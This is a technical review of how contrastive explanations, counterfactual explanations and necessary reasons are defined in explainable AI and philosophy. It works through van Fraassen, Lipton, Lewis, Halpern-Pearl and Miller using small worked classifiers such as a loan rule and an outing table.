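# Contrastive, counterfactual and necessary explanations in AI: where the definitions agree and where they diverge

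## What is being explained: questions, classifiers and two examples

Contrastive explanations, counterfactual explanations and necessary reasons answer questions about a single decision by an automated system. They explain why the system gave one output and not another, or what would have changed the output. Philosophers worked on such questions long before AI researchers did, and social scientists have studied how people ask and answer them. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions intelligible, have since written definitions that a program can compute. There are many more definitions than names, and while some definitions are equivalent or imply others, some give incompatible answers for the same decision.

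### Three questions about one refusal

A bank uses a program to decide on loans, and the program turns an applicant down. The applicant can ask at least three things:

- Why did the bank refuse me?
- Why did the bank refuse me rather than accept me?
- What would have got me accepted?

An applicant who asks "Why did the bank refuse me?" wants the grounds for the refusal and names no alternative. Adding "rather than accept me" narrows the question, because the answer can leave out everything that refused and accepted applicants have in common. If the applicant instead asks "What would have got me accepted?", a complete answer could be the application form with different figures filled in, without any reason for the refusal.

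Authors sort these questions differently. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. The answer to "why?" is that Alice is not eligible because her income is $20,000, and the answer to "why not?" is that she would have been eligible with an income of $35,000.

Recourse means the ways a person can reverse an unfavourable automated decision. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) starts with a bank refusing a mortgage to a 28-year-old software engineer. She asks why the bank rejected her and what she can do to get the loan in future. A page later, the survey rewrites her "why" as "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?", which asks for a different set of feature values rather than a reason. A thesis chapter in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) also starts with a refused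 borrower, a homeowner named Mario who wants to renovate. It describes contrastive explanations as counterfactual scenarios in which the outcome is different.

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) classifies the questions in yet another way. It puts "why not" and "what if" questions in one class and "how" questions in another. By "how" it means how to modify the system so that the same information yields a better outcome. For the loan applicant, that would mean changing the bank's rule but not the application.

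A change that would have worked in the past may not work next time. Karimi and colleagues also point out that a recommendation for the future usually assumes that the world stays the same.

### Classifiers, instances and classes

A *classifier* is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of several labels, the *classes*. The description consists of *features*, such as income or temperature, each with a range of possible values. An *instance* is a list of values, one for every feature. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses "instance" for the list together with its class, but Amgoud and Cooper use it for the list alone, as this report does from here on. Both papers require that every list of values has a class and that every class has at least one member. If a class had no members, nobody could say what input would have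 led to it.

The classifier may be a neural network, a decision tree or a rule written by hand. Logical definitions of explanation mostly apply to all of these in the same way, because they depend only on which class each instance receives. Two programs with the same input-output table therefore get the same explanations, even if they work differently inside.

This also simplifies questions about causation. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, observe that a classifier is a causal system with only two layers, the inputs and the output, so philosophical disputes about causal chains and histories do not arise. They do arise once someone asks what caused the inputs. Finding a profile that the bank would have accepted requires knowing the classifier, but finding actions that would produce this profile also requires knowing how an applicant's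 income, savings and other features affect one another.

### Fact and foil

In the question "why P rather than Q?", P is the *fact*, which happened, and Q is the *foil*, which did not. The terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose difference condition specifies what an answer to such a question must cite. Miller (2017) adopts them for AI in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences. He concludes that people who ask only "why P?" generally have a foil in mind. For example, an applicant who asks "Why did the bank refuse me?" probably means "rather than accept me", though she could also mean "rather than my neighbour".

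Miller also distinguishes two things that other authors both call "the counterfactual". A foil is an outcome that did not occur. A counterfactual, in Miller's usage, is a hypothetical case in which a *cause* did not occur. In the loan example, acceptance is the foil, and an application with different figures is the counterfactual. Much of the confusion over names comes from conflating the two. A method that outputs a changed application has found a counterfactual and reached a foil, so an author can name it after either.

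### Necessary, sufficient, minimal

A condition is *sufficient* for a class if every instance that meets the condition is in the class. It is *necessary* if every instance in the class meets it. Liu and Lorini have an example that shows the two coming apart. Their bank accepts applicants who are employed and who are also either male or property owners. Employment is necessary for acceptance, since nobody without a job gets the loan, but it is not sufficient, since an employed woman who rents gets a refusal. Being employed and owning property is sufficient, but it is not necessary, because an employed man who rents gets the loan too. (The rule is unfair on purpose. Liu and Lorini use it to show how explanations can expose bias.)

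These conditions apply to a class as a whole. To explain one decision, an author has to say what is necessary or sufficient for *this* applicant's refusal. Logicians have done that in more than one way, so "necessary reason" has more than one definition.

Most definitions also require that an explanation contain nothing superfluous. Suppose someone can get into a house with the front-door key, or with the garage key and the inner-door key together. A set of keys that gets them in is *subset-minimal* if no proper subset of it also gets them in. The garage and inner-door keys are subset-minimal, because neither is enough alone. A set that gets them in is *cardinality-minimal* if no set with fewer keys also does. The garage and inner-door keys are not cardinality-minimal, because the front-door key is enough by itself. Every cardinality-minimal set is subset-minimal, but the converse is false.

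Logicians define a contrastive explanation, or CXp, as a set of features such that changing only those features can change the class. Ignatiev and colleagues require the set to be subset-minimal, so that no feature can be dropped from it. *Why this and not that?* (2025) formalises questions of the form "Why P, but not Q?", and in one special case its framework yields only the cardinality-minimal CXps, which have the fewest features. An applicant could therefore receive a two-feature explanation under the first definition that the second excludes, because changing some other feature alone would also change the class. Definitions based on the nearest counterfactual instead minimise the distance between the old input and the new one.

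### The same names for different things

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, cite several works on contrastive and counterfactual explanation, published between 1982 and 2020 in philosophy, social science and AI. They remark in a footnote that the definitions in these works are sometimes variations or refinements of one another but "are not always compatible".

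The names do little to distinguish the definitions, and some authors use them interchangeably. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) opens its section "Counterfactual explanations" by defining a *contrastive* explanation as the minimal changes to an instance that alter the model's decision. A few lines later, it defines a counterfactual explanation as the nearest example in the training data with a different label. These definitions describe different things, since the nearest such example may differ from the instance in more ways than are needed to change the decision.

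Karimi and colleagues define contrastive explanations as the plausible inputs that receive another output, and add that these may also be called counterfactual explanations. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) use "contrastive" for much the same kind of object, because "counterfactual" already has a related but different meaning in statistical work on causality. They credit a 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues with introducing contrastive explanations to XAI, but the survey by Karimi and colleagues lists that paper's method as "CF Expl.", for counterfactual explanation.

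Other authors treat one term as a kind of the other, but they disagree about which is broader. Karimi and colleagues use "counterfactual" as the broader term. It covers both the profile that would have got the loan and the actions that would have produced that profile, and only the profile is a contrastive explanation. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) instead uses "contrastive" as the broader term, covering counterfactuals, adversarial examples (small changes to an input, chosen to make the model err) and semi-factuals ("even if" statements about changes that leave the outcome as it was). Čyras and colleagues also treat counterfactuals as a kind of contrastive explanation. Including semi-factuals stretches the word "contrastive" a long way, because the change a semi-factual describes never produces the foil. "Even if you had earned a little more, the bank would have refused you"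 may be useful to know, but by itself it does not explain why the bank refused rather than accepted.

Other papers distinguish contrastive from counterfactual explanations. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) calls the terms "not synonymous", though it concedes that people often use them interchangeably. It ties counterfactual explanation to interventions on causes and contrastive explanation to the question "Why x rather than y?". The meta-survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) also distinguishes them by question, with "Why x and not y?" for contrastive explanations and "What if?" for counterfactual ones. *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Stepin et al., 2021) describes contrastive explanations as justifying why an output is not different and counterfactual explanations as showing how it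 could be changed. This division is reasonable, but not everyone shares it. It assigns "Why not?" to contrastive explanations, whereas Amgoud and Cooper assign it to counterfactuals.

Liu and Lorini note that many XAI researchers consider contrastive and counterfactual explanation closely related or even interchangeable, and then test the claim. For features that take only two values, they compare contrastive explanations (CXps) with counterfactual conditionals, statements of the form "if these features had been otherwise, the class would have been different". Every CXp implies such a conditional, but the reverse can fail because a conditional may mention features that did not need to change. When the explanation cites a single feature, the two coincide.

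Ignatiev and colleagues, who allow features to take more than two values, stress another difference. A CXp needs only one changed input that receives another class, while the philosophers' counterfactual conditional has to hold in all of the closest cases in which its "if" clause is true. For example, a loan applicant might be accepted after changing to one job but refused after changing to another. It would then be true that changing jobs *can* get the applicant the loan, but false that it *will*.

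So it is safer to judge a definition by its content than by its name. The relevant content is what the definition returns (a cause, a changed input, a set of features or a formula), whether the change it describes can or must alter the class, and which foil it uses.

### The outing table and the loan rule

Two small classifiers illustrate most of the differences. The outing table, from Amgoud and Cooper, recommends where to take a friend based on the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and the friend's favourite activity (climbing, reading or skiing). It recommends the beach in hot weather, whatever the activity. It recommends the mountain in mild weather if the friend likes climbing, and in freezing weather if the friend likes skiing. Otherwise, it recommends the cinema.

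| Temperature | Activity | Class |
|---|---|---|
| hot | climbing | beach |
| hot | reading | beach |
| hot | skiing | beach |
| mild | climbing | mountain |
| mild | reading | cinema |
| mild | skiing | cinema |
| freezing | climbing | cinema |
| freezing | reading | cinema |
| freezing | skiing | mountain |

These nine rows are the whole classifier, so readers can check a claim about it against them. The choice of foil matters because there are three classes, and "why the cinema rather than the mountain?" is a different question from "why the cinema rather than the beach?" The feature values are labels, so without an added measure of distance, freezing is no further from hot than mild is, and we can only count how many features differ between two rows.

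The bank's loan rule uses two features, income and savings, each a whole number from 0 to 10, and accepts an application when income + savings is at least 10. The refused applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 4, written (4, 4), for a total of 8. Of the 121 possible applications, the rule accepts 66 and refuses 55. Because there are only two classes, "rather than accepted" means the same as "rather than any other class", as Darwiche and Ji note of two-class classifiers in general. The size of a change matters here because the features are numeric. A definition that measures distance distinguishes raising income by 1 from raising it by 6, but a definition that counts changed features treats them alike because each alters one feature.

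In the outing table, the main definitions agree on the instance (hot, climbing), which is classified as beach, but disagree on (freezing, reading), which is classified as cinema.

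## Contrastive questions in philosophy

Philosophers of science took up contrast because every event has many causes, and a cause that explains the event to one person may explain nothing to another. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may explain it by the drought, and a member of the World Health Organization by the government's failure to store enough food. They can agree about all the causes and still give different explanations, because the peasant is answering why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the WHO member is answering why there is one in India rather than in other countries.

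### The contrast class

The best-known early theory of contrastive questions is in van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980). Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than hand it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the question about handing it back but not the one about other fruit. Van Fraassen credits the point to unpublished work that Bengt Hansson circulated in 1974.

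In this theory, a why-question has three components: the *topic* P, which the asker wants explained; the *contrast class* X, a set of alternatives that includes P; and the *relevance relation* R, which determines what counts as a reason. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives this answer is committed to saying that P and A are true, that everything else in X is false, and that A is the sort of reason R requires.

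A change in R can alter the answer while the contrast stays the same. Suppose a father asks his son why the porch light is on. Normally he wants a reason such as "because we are expecting company". But if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit, he wants to hear about the switch. In both cases he is asking why the light is on rather than off. Most formal definitions for classifiers fix R in advance by accepting only feature values as reasons, so the asker can at most choose X. For the instance (freezing, reading) in the outing table, X could be all three classes or only the cinema and the mountain.

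Van Fraassen holds that a why-question arises, and so deserves an answer, only if the speakers' background knowledge implies that P is the one true member of X and does not rule out every possible reason for P. For example, it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has a disease that they both have.

Van Fraassen was less sure what makes an answer good. It has to favour P over the rest of X, and Hansson had proposed that A is a good answer if, given A, P is more probable than the members of X are on average. But an answer can pass this test without naming a cause. People who take vitamin C for a cold almost always recover, so "because she took vitamin C" passes as an answer to "why did she recover rather than stay ill?", even if she would have recovered without it. A falling barometer would also pass as an explanation of a storm. Naming the alternatives makes the question more precise,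 but separating causes from correlates requires something more.

### The bank robber and the barn

Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) made the same point with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." The priest wants to know why Sutton robs rather than leads an honest life. Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than grocery shops, and takes for granted that he would rob something.

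Germund Hesslow turned the idea into a test for causes in a series of papers in the 1980s. He proposed that people explain differences, namely why an object has a property that some comparison objects lack. An adequate explanation must cite something that the object has and the comparison objects do not, and without which the object would have lacked the property too.

Suppose a barn burned down after a smoker dropped a cigarette in its dry hay. The cigarette, the hay and the oxygen in the air were all causes. If we compare the barn with its neighbours, which also contained dry hay and oxygen, only the cigarette explains the fire. If we compare it with a barn where someone dropped a cigarette into wet hay, the dryness of the hay explains the fire instead. A red door that no other barn has would be a difference in both comparisons, but it fails the causal condition. Hansson's test has no such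 condition, so the vitamin passes. *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (Hilton, 1991) builds a psychological model of everyday explanation on Hesslow's proposals.

### Lewis and Lipton on the same journey

For David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the birth of the driver's grandmother. Lewis is willing to call the whole truth about this history "the whole explanation", though nobody could ever state it. (Van Fraassen disagrees. He thinks that an omniscient being would have the information to answer every why-question, but that the information by itself would not be an explanation.)

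Adding "rather than" to a why-question indicates which part of the causal history the asker wants. On Lewis's account, she wants information about the actual history that would not also have applied to the history of the alternative, had the alternative happened. His example is why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. He went because Monash University in Melbourne invited him, and that invitation would presumably have played no part in a trip to Oxford. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would equally have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it does not explain the contrast.

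Lipton makes a different comparison. Since Q did not happen, there is an actual history of its not happening, and his *difference condition* uses that history instead of an imagined one. For "why P rather than Q?", the two accounts require the following:

- **Lewis:** cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred.
- **Lipton:** cite a cause of P, together with the absence of a corresponding event in the actual history of not-Q.

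Both accounts allow the Monash invitation to explain why Lewis went to Melbourne rather than Oxford if Oxford did not invite him. They give different answers if Oxford invited him too. The Monash invitation still meets Lewis's condition, because it was a cause of his going to Melbourne and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. It fails Lipton's condition, because the corresponding event, an invitation from Oxford, did occur. Lipton takes it as clear that the Monash invitation does not explain the choice in this case, and it is hard to disagree, since "because Monash invited him" does not answer "why not Oxford?" when both universities invited him.

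Lipton's version of Lewis's account concerns particular events. Lewis himself wrote more loosely of "information", and the information that *his destination* had invited him would have applied to Oxford too. Lipton considers a similar repair, which rules out any cause of a *type* that would also have caused Q. It gives the right result when both universities invite Lewis. But if Lewis only ever goes where he is invited, an invitation would have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford even when only Monash in fact invited him. The repaired account therefore rules out Monash's invitation in this case too, where it is a good explanation.

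| Does the Monash invitation explain "Monash rather than Oxford"? | Lewis, particular events | Lewis, types of event | Lipton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Monash invites | yes | no | yes |
| Both invite | yes | no | no |

One weakness of the difference condition is the word "corresponding". Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence has no bearing on why he did not go to Oxford. Lipton admits that he has no principled definition of the word, but says it is usually clear in practice which absence matters. The condition also does not fit every contrast. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, and a particle swerved rather than going straight because it passed through a field. There is only one thermometer and one particle, so there is no second case from which anything could be absent. "Why did the bank refuse me rather than accept me?" has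 the same form, since it concerns a single application.

### Does "rather than" mean more than "and not"?

Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", so philosophers do not need a special theory of contrast. If P rules out Q, explaining P is enough. Only one of Johnson and Christie could win the race, so once we know why Johnson won, we also know why Christie did not. Lipton calls this the exclusion model.

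He replies by supposing that the same race took place at high altitude, where Johnson runs especially well and Christie does not. The altitude may then explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why Johnson won rather than Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. But Johnson's victory excluded a victory by either rival, so on the exclusion model anything that explains one contrast should explain the other.

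The model works less well when P and Q could both have happened. Paresis is a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If Smith has paresis and Jones does not, we can explain why Smith rather than Jones contracted it by pointing out that only Smith had syphilis. This explanation does not depend on exclusion, because Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting paresis. Lewis's account has the opposite problem here, because it is too permissive. Smith's syphilis would not have caused paresis in Jones, whatever Jones's medical history, so it meets Lewis's condition even if Jones had syphilis too.

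Temple could still say that answering the question requires two explanations, one of Smith's paresis and one of Jones's good health. But that is too strict, at least if explaining Smith's paresis means showing why he was bound to get it. Van Fraassen describes a mother who asks why her eldest son, the mayor of his town, has paresis. If she is comparing him with her other sons, untreated syphilis is a good answer. If she has just learned that everyone in his country club has had untreated syphilis, there is no answer. Syphilis completely answers the question about the brothers, even though the club members show that it is not sufficient for paresis.

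A good contrastive explanation need not be sufficient for the fact. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of small animals. Having six legs explains why the program labels a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", but it isn't enough for the label "beetle", because bees and flies have six legs too. Similarly, in the outing table, mild weather explains why a climber gets the mountain today when a climber in freezing weather gets the cinema, but a reader in mild weather also gets the cinema.

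A sufficient condition does not always explain a contrast either. Lipton points out that deducing the rise of mercury in a thermometer from laws and initial conditions would show why the mercury rose rather than fell, but probably not why it rose rather than broke the glass, since the deduction would assume that the glass held. He also discusses a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of sufficient conditions for the smoke would include many things the engine needs to run at all, and an owner who removed one of them might only disable the car. To repair it, she needs to know why it is smoking rather than running normally.

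Lipton thinks that contrastive explanations still provide "sufficiency on the cheap", because the difference they cite is enough once everything fact and foil share is held fixed. This does not hold in the paresis case, since giving Jones syphilis too would not have been enough to give him paresis.

### Foils that could also have happened

The phrase "rather than" suggests that only one of two things could happen, so it is odd that people use it for Smith and Jones, who could both have paresis. Lipton's explanation is that we would like to compare Smith with himself as he would have been without paresis. Nobody can observe that Smith, so we compare him with someone similar who did not fall ill. The explicit contrast between Smith and Jones is compatible, but it stands in for an incompatible one between Smith's having paresis and his not having it.

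Petri Ylikoski develops this into a stricter view, on which the fact and the foil proper must be exclusive alternatives. The foil is then an imagined outcome for the same object, and an actual second case is only a surrogate for it. A blog post, *Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"*, uses an example to argue that the imagined outcome comes first. Suppose a woman with a well-paid job and black shoes bought a house, while her friend, a philosopher with red shoes, did not. Their jobs explain the contrast because she would not have bought the house if she had been a philosopher. Their shoes do not explain it, since she would still have bought the house in red shoes. Comparing two people can therefore suggest a cause, but only a claim about what would have happened to one of them shows that it is a cause. Hesslow's causal condition has the same effect.

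Gijsbers, in *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, denies that Jones is a foil. He calls the Smith and Jones question a "contrast of parallels", in which two facts each have their own alternative. Smith got paresis rather than not getting it, and Jones did not get it rather than getting it. The same generalisation, which links paresis to syphilis, explains both facts. Gijsbers and Ylikoski would both accept "only Smith had syphilis" as an answer, so their dispute is about the form of the question.

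Van Bouwel and Weber sort contrasts by what changes between the fact and the foil, as Miller reports. All three of their types can come up with the outing table, when a friend who wants to read in freezing weather gets the cinema:

- A *P-contrast* compares properties of one object: why the cinema rather than the mountain?
- An *O-contrast* compares two objects: why the cinema for him, when his sister gets the mountain?
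- A *T-contrast* compares one object at two times: why the cinema today, when he got the mountain last week?

Suppose the sister wants to ski and the weather is also freezing for her. The activity is then the only difference between her and the friend, so it explains the contrast. Now suppose that last week the weather was mild and the friend wanted to climb. Both features differ, and either change alone would have changed the outcome from the mountain to the cinema, because (mild, reading) and (freezing, climbing) both lead to the cinema. Lipton's difference condition requires a difference, but he leaves open what an explanation should cite when there are several.

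The P-contrast provides no second case, so the asker has to imagine one, and she must choose between the two rows in the table that lead to the mountain. With an actual foil, she does not have to choose. An actual foil also holds fixed whatever the two cases share, even if she does not know what that is. Lipton considers this one of the main reasons people ask about actual foils.

### Is every explanation contrastive?

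Many philosophers have concluded that all explanation is contrastive, even when nobody mentions a foil. Khalifa, a self-described "explanatory contrastivist", lists support for this view from work on explanation in chemistry, biology, neuroscience and the social sciences. He also lists Lewis's essay, although Lewis distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones and thinks that some events have only a plain explanation.

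Lewis is discussing chance events, which have causal histories that we can say a good deal about. But if a process is random, its history up to the outcome would have been the same had the other outcome occurred, so nothing explains why one happened *rather than* the other. Lewis adds that this holds however probable the actual outcome was. In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Sober also argues that contrast limits what probabilistic hypotheses can explain. Classifiers as defined here always give the same class to the same instance, so they do not raise this problem.

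According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber deny that a question such as "why does this object have property P?" always has a hidden foil. They say people ask plain questions like this out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive questions when something has surprised them. The answer to a plain question has to trace an unbroken causal chain. Other critics, including David-Hillel Ruben, John Carroll and Michael Strevens, analyse contrastive explanation in terms of plain explanation, whereas contrastivists do the reverse. These critics hold that explaining why P rather than Q consists at least partly in explaining P.

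A contrastivist can answer that "why P?" means "why P rather than not-P?" This gives every question a foil, but the foil doesn't narrow down the relevant causes. Miller reports Lipton's own argument that answering such a question amounts to giving all the causes of P. If a foil has to rule out some causes as irrelevant, then curiosity and chance both provide examples of explanation without a foil. None of these objections refutes the weaker claim that a foil changes which causes explain P, and the formal definitions of contrastive explanation require nothing stronger.

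### Absent causes and alternative effects

As Miller observes, "counterfactual" can mean an absent cause, as in theories of causation, or an alternative effect, which is the foil. We reason forward from an absent cause to what would have followed, but we have to reason backward from a foil to what would have come before, and Lipton stresses how indeterminate this is. For example, we can't tell what would have been different earlier if Johnson had lost the race. Lewis held that, on the standard reading of such a statement, nothing earlier would have been different except for a small last-minute miracle. Lipton objects that this undermines Lewis's own account of contrast. If the past had been the same and Lewis had somehow ended up in Oxford, there would be no basis for saying that his liking for good friends would have caused the trip and the Monash invitation would not.

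For the loan rule, the forward question has a single answer. With savings of 6, the applicant at (4, 4) would have had a total of 10, and the bank would have accepted her. The backward question, what her application would have been if the bank had accepted her, has 66 possible answers, one for each application that the rule accepts. She could instead ask why the bank refused her rather than her neighbour, who applied with (4, 7). Their incomes are the same, so this question holds income fixed at 4 and leaves five possible answers, with savings from 6 to 10.

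## Contrastive causes in structural causal models

Lipton's difference condition does not specify what counts as a cause or which absent event is the "corresponding" one. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) specifies both with structural causal models, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had used to define the causes of particular events.

### Structural equations and actual causes

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model fix the *exogenous* variables, and each *endogenous* variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the exogenous values determine all the endogenous ones. A full list of exogenous values is called a *context*.

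The equations have a direction. If X = U + Y, changing Y changes X, but setting X directly does not change Y. An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Solving the new equations shows what would have happened under the intervention.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. The model needs three equations:

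- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Lawyers use the "but-for" test, on which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Suzy's throw fails this test, because without it Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle. Halpern's definition therefore uses three conditions. The values X = x are an *actual cause* of an outcome if:

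- **AC1:** X = x and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set of variables (possibly empty) such that, if we hold them at their actual values and give X some other value, the outcome does not happen.
- **AC3:** No proper subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle without it, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The earlier versions of AC2, from 2001 and 2005, also let us suppose things that did not happen, such as Billy not throwing, so they needed an extra condition to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause. All three versions count any single event that passes the but-for test as a cause.

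AC3 matters when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose lightning strikes a forest, someone also drops a match, and either would have been enough to start a fire. The fire would still have started if only one of them had been removed, so the actual cause is the two together. Each is then only part of a cause, though Halpern notes that in ordinary language we often call such parts causes. Miller calls any subset of an actual cause a *partial cause*.

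The conditions are simpler for a classifier, because its features do not affect one another. Apart from the trivial case in which the output counts as its own cause, a set of features with their actual values is an actual cause of the class if and only if those features form a CXp. In the outing table, the class cinema has two actual causes for the instance (freezing, reading). Freezing is one, because hot weather would have led to the beach, and reading is the other, because skiing would have led to the mountain.

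These are causes of the program's output. The published version of *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) points out that having eight legs can cause a classifier to label an animal "spider", though it does not make the animal a spider.

### Miller's five conditions

A contrastive cause, for Miller, is a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. Both halves concern the same variables, with their actual values x in one half and alternative values y in the other. The pair is a contrastive cause of "P rather than Q" if:

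- **CAC1:** X = x is a partial cause of P.
- **CAC2:** Q did not happen.
- **CAC3:** Some intervention produces a hypothetical case in which Q happens and X = y is a partial cause of it.
- **CAC4:** x and y differ in every variable.
- **CAC5:** No larger set of variables satisfies CAC1 to CAC4.

CAC4, the difference condition, defines "corresponding" as the same variable with another value. CAC3 provides the second case missing from questions such as "Why did the bank refuse me rather than accept me?" Miller presents the definition as a version of Lipton's account, but it also draws on Lewis's, since CAC3 uses a hypothetical case in which the foil happened. If the foil is impossible, there is no such case and so no contrastive cause. Miller thinks the right answer is then that the foil is impossible.

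His main example is a program that classifies arthropods by five features. The table is simplified for illustration, and the program outputs "unknown" for any combination not in it.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Two contrastive causes explain why the program labeled an image "bee" rather than "fly": the image shows a stinger rather than none, and four wings rather than two. Each of the five feature values is an actual cause of "bee", because changing any one of them can produce "unknown". For the same reason, each value in the fly's row is an actual cause of "fly". CAC4 excludes legs, eyes and compound eyes, because bees and flies have the same values for these features in this table. The stinger and wing differences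 do not combine into one larger pair, because each value is an actual cause by itself and AC3 does not allow an actual cause to contain anything superfluous.

If we change the number of wings to two and leave the stinger, the output is "unknown", because no row of the table has that combination. Removing the stinger and leaving four wings also gives "unknown". A contrastive cause therefore need not bring about the foil. A counterfactual explanation with "fly" as its target must bring it about, so it has to change both features. If the target is any class other than "bee", changing any one of the five features is enough. For example, giving the bee seven legs changes the output to "unknown", but that doesn't explain how bees differ from flies.

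### Do all the contrastive causes together produce the foil?

Miller's Theorem 1 covers this. It applies to any largest possible set of contrastive causes that does not give one variable two different values. According to the theorem, making all the changes in such a set brings about the foil and prevents the fact. This is true of the bee, since a bee without a stinger and with two wings matches the fly's row exactly.

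It is not true in general, and the outing table provides a counterexample. The question "why the cinema rather than the mountain?", asked about (freezing, reading), has three contrastive causes:

- freezing rather than mild
- reading rather than climbing
- reading rather than skiing

The last two conflict, so there are two largest sets. Changing to mild and climbing leads to the mountain, as the theorem implies, but changing to mild and skiing leads to the cinema again, because "mild" comes from one mountain row and "skiing" from the other. Miller's proof assumes that any such combination can be extended to a case of the foil, and this one can't. The arthropod table avoids the problem because it has only one row for flies, so all the alternative values come from the same case.

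The loan rule shows a related problem. The applicant at (4, 4) asks why the bank refused her rather than accepted her. By Miller's conditions, one contrastive cause is that her income was 4 rather than 3. Someone with an income of 3 and savings of 7 would have been accepted, and the income of 3 would have been a cause of the acceptance, since an income of 2 with the same savings would have led to a refusal. CAC3 allows this because it does not limit how far the hypothetical case may be from the actual one. A definition based on the nearest counterfactual would not return a lower income, whether it measures distance by the number of changed features or by the total size of the changes.

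### What the questioner does not know

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) define an explanation as a fact that is not known for certain but, if true, would be an actual cause. What explains an outcome therefore depends on what the questioner knows, which they represent by the set of contexts she considers possible.

Miller extends this idea to contrastive causes. A pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ explains "P rather than Q" to a questioner if:

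- **AEX1:** She is certain that P happened and Q did not.
- **AEX2:** The pair is a contrastive cause in every context she considers possible in which X = x. (The underlying causes need only satisfy AC1 and AC2 here, so they may contain superfluous parts.)
- **AEX3:** No proper subset of X satisfies AEX2.
- **AEX4:** She is uncertain whether X = x, and also whether X = y in the hypothetical case.

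For example, the program outputs "unknown" for a spider that has lost a leg. The questioner knows that the animal has eight eyes and no stinger, but not how many legs it has. The explanation of "unknown rather than spider" is that the image shows seven legs rather than eight.

Only one row of the table leads to "bee", so anyone who knows the table and the output can infer the stinger and the four wings. Because they are then certain of both, AEX4 has the odd consequence that neither can explain the output to them. Miller accepts a similar result in an example about planning, on the grounds that the questioner can infer the answer herself. But people often fail to infer what follows from what they know, and being reminded of a stinger could well help someone who had not thought of it.

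Miller also gives a more general definition for a questioner who does not know how the program works. The explanation can then include a statement about the program, such as which features a spider must have, as well as facts about the image.

### Comparing two actual cases

"Why did the bank refuse me when it accepted my neighbour?" compares two things that both happened. Miller first called such questions *congruent* and questions with an imagined foil *alternative*, then renamed the two types *bi-factual* and *counterfactual* in the published version. The bi-factual definition is simpler because the values y come from a second actual case rather than an imagined one.

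In the earlier example, the friend gets the cinema today, when the weather is freezing and he wants to read, but got the mountain last week, when it was mild and he wanted to climb. Lipton left open which difference to cite, but Miller's definition includes every difference that is a partial cause in both cases. The explanation is therefore that the weather is freezing rather than mild and that the friend wants to read rather than climb. It omits skiing because he did not want to ski on either occasion.

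The two cases may also involve different models. If a bank has retrained its model since last year, the explanation may be a changed equation rather than a changed feature. The definition also covers questions about why two cases had the *same* outcome, when the questioner expected the change in the model to change the outcome.

Miller wrote in 2021 that he knew of no work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions, though there was some demand for answers to them. He cited a study of clinicians who used AI for diagnosis in intensive care. Some wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

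### The match that nobody dropped

Miller based his definition of contrastive explanation on Halpern and Pearl's original definition of explanation, which Halpern has since replaced. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) shows that Miller's definition has the same faults as the original.

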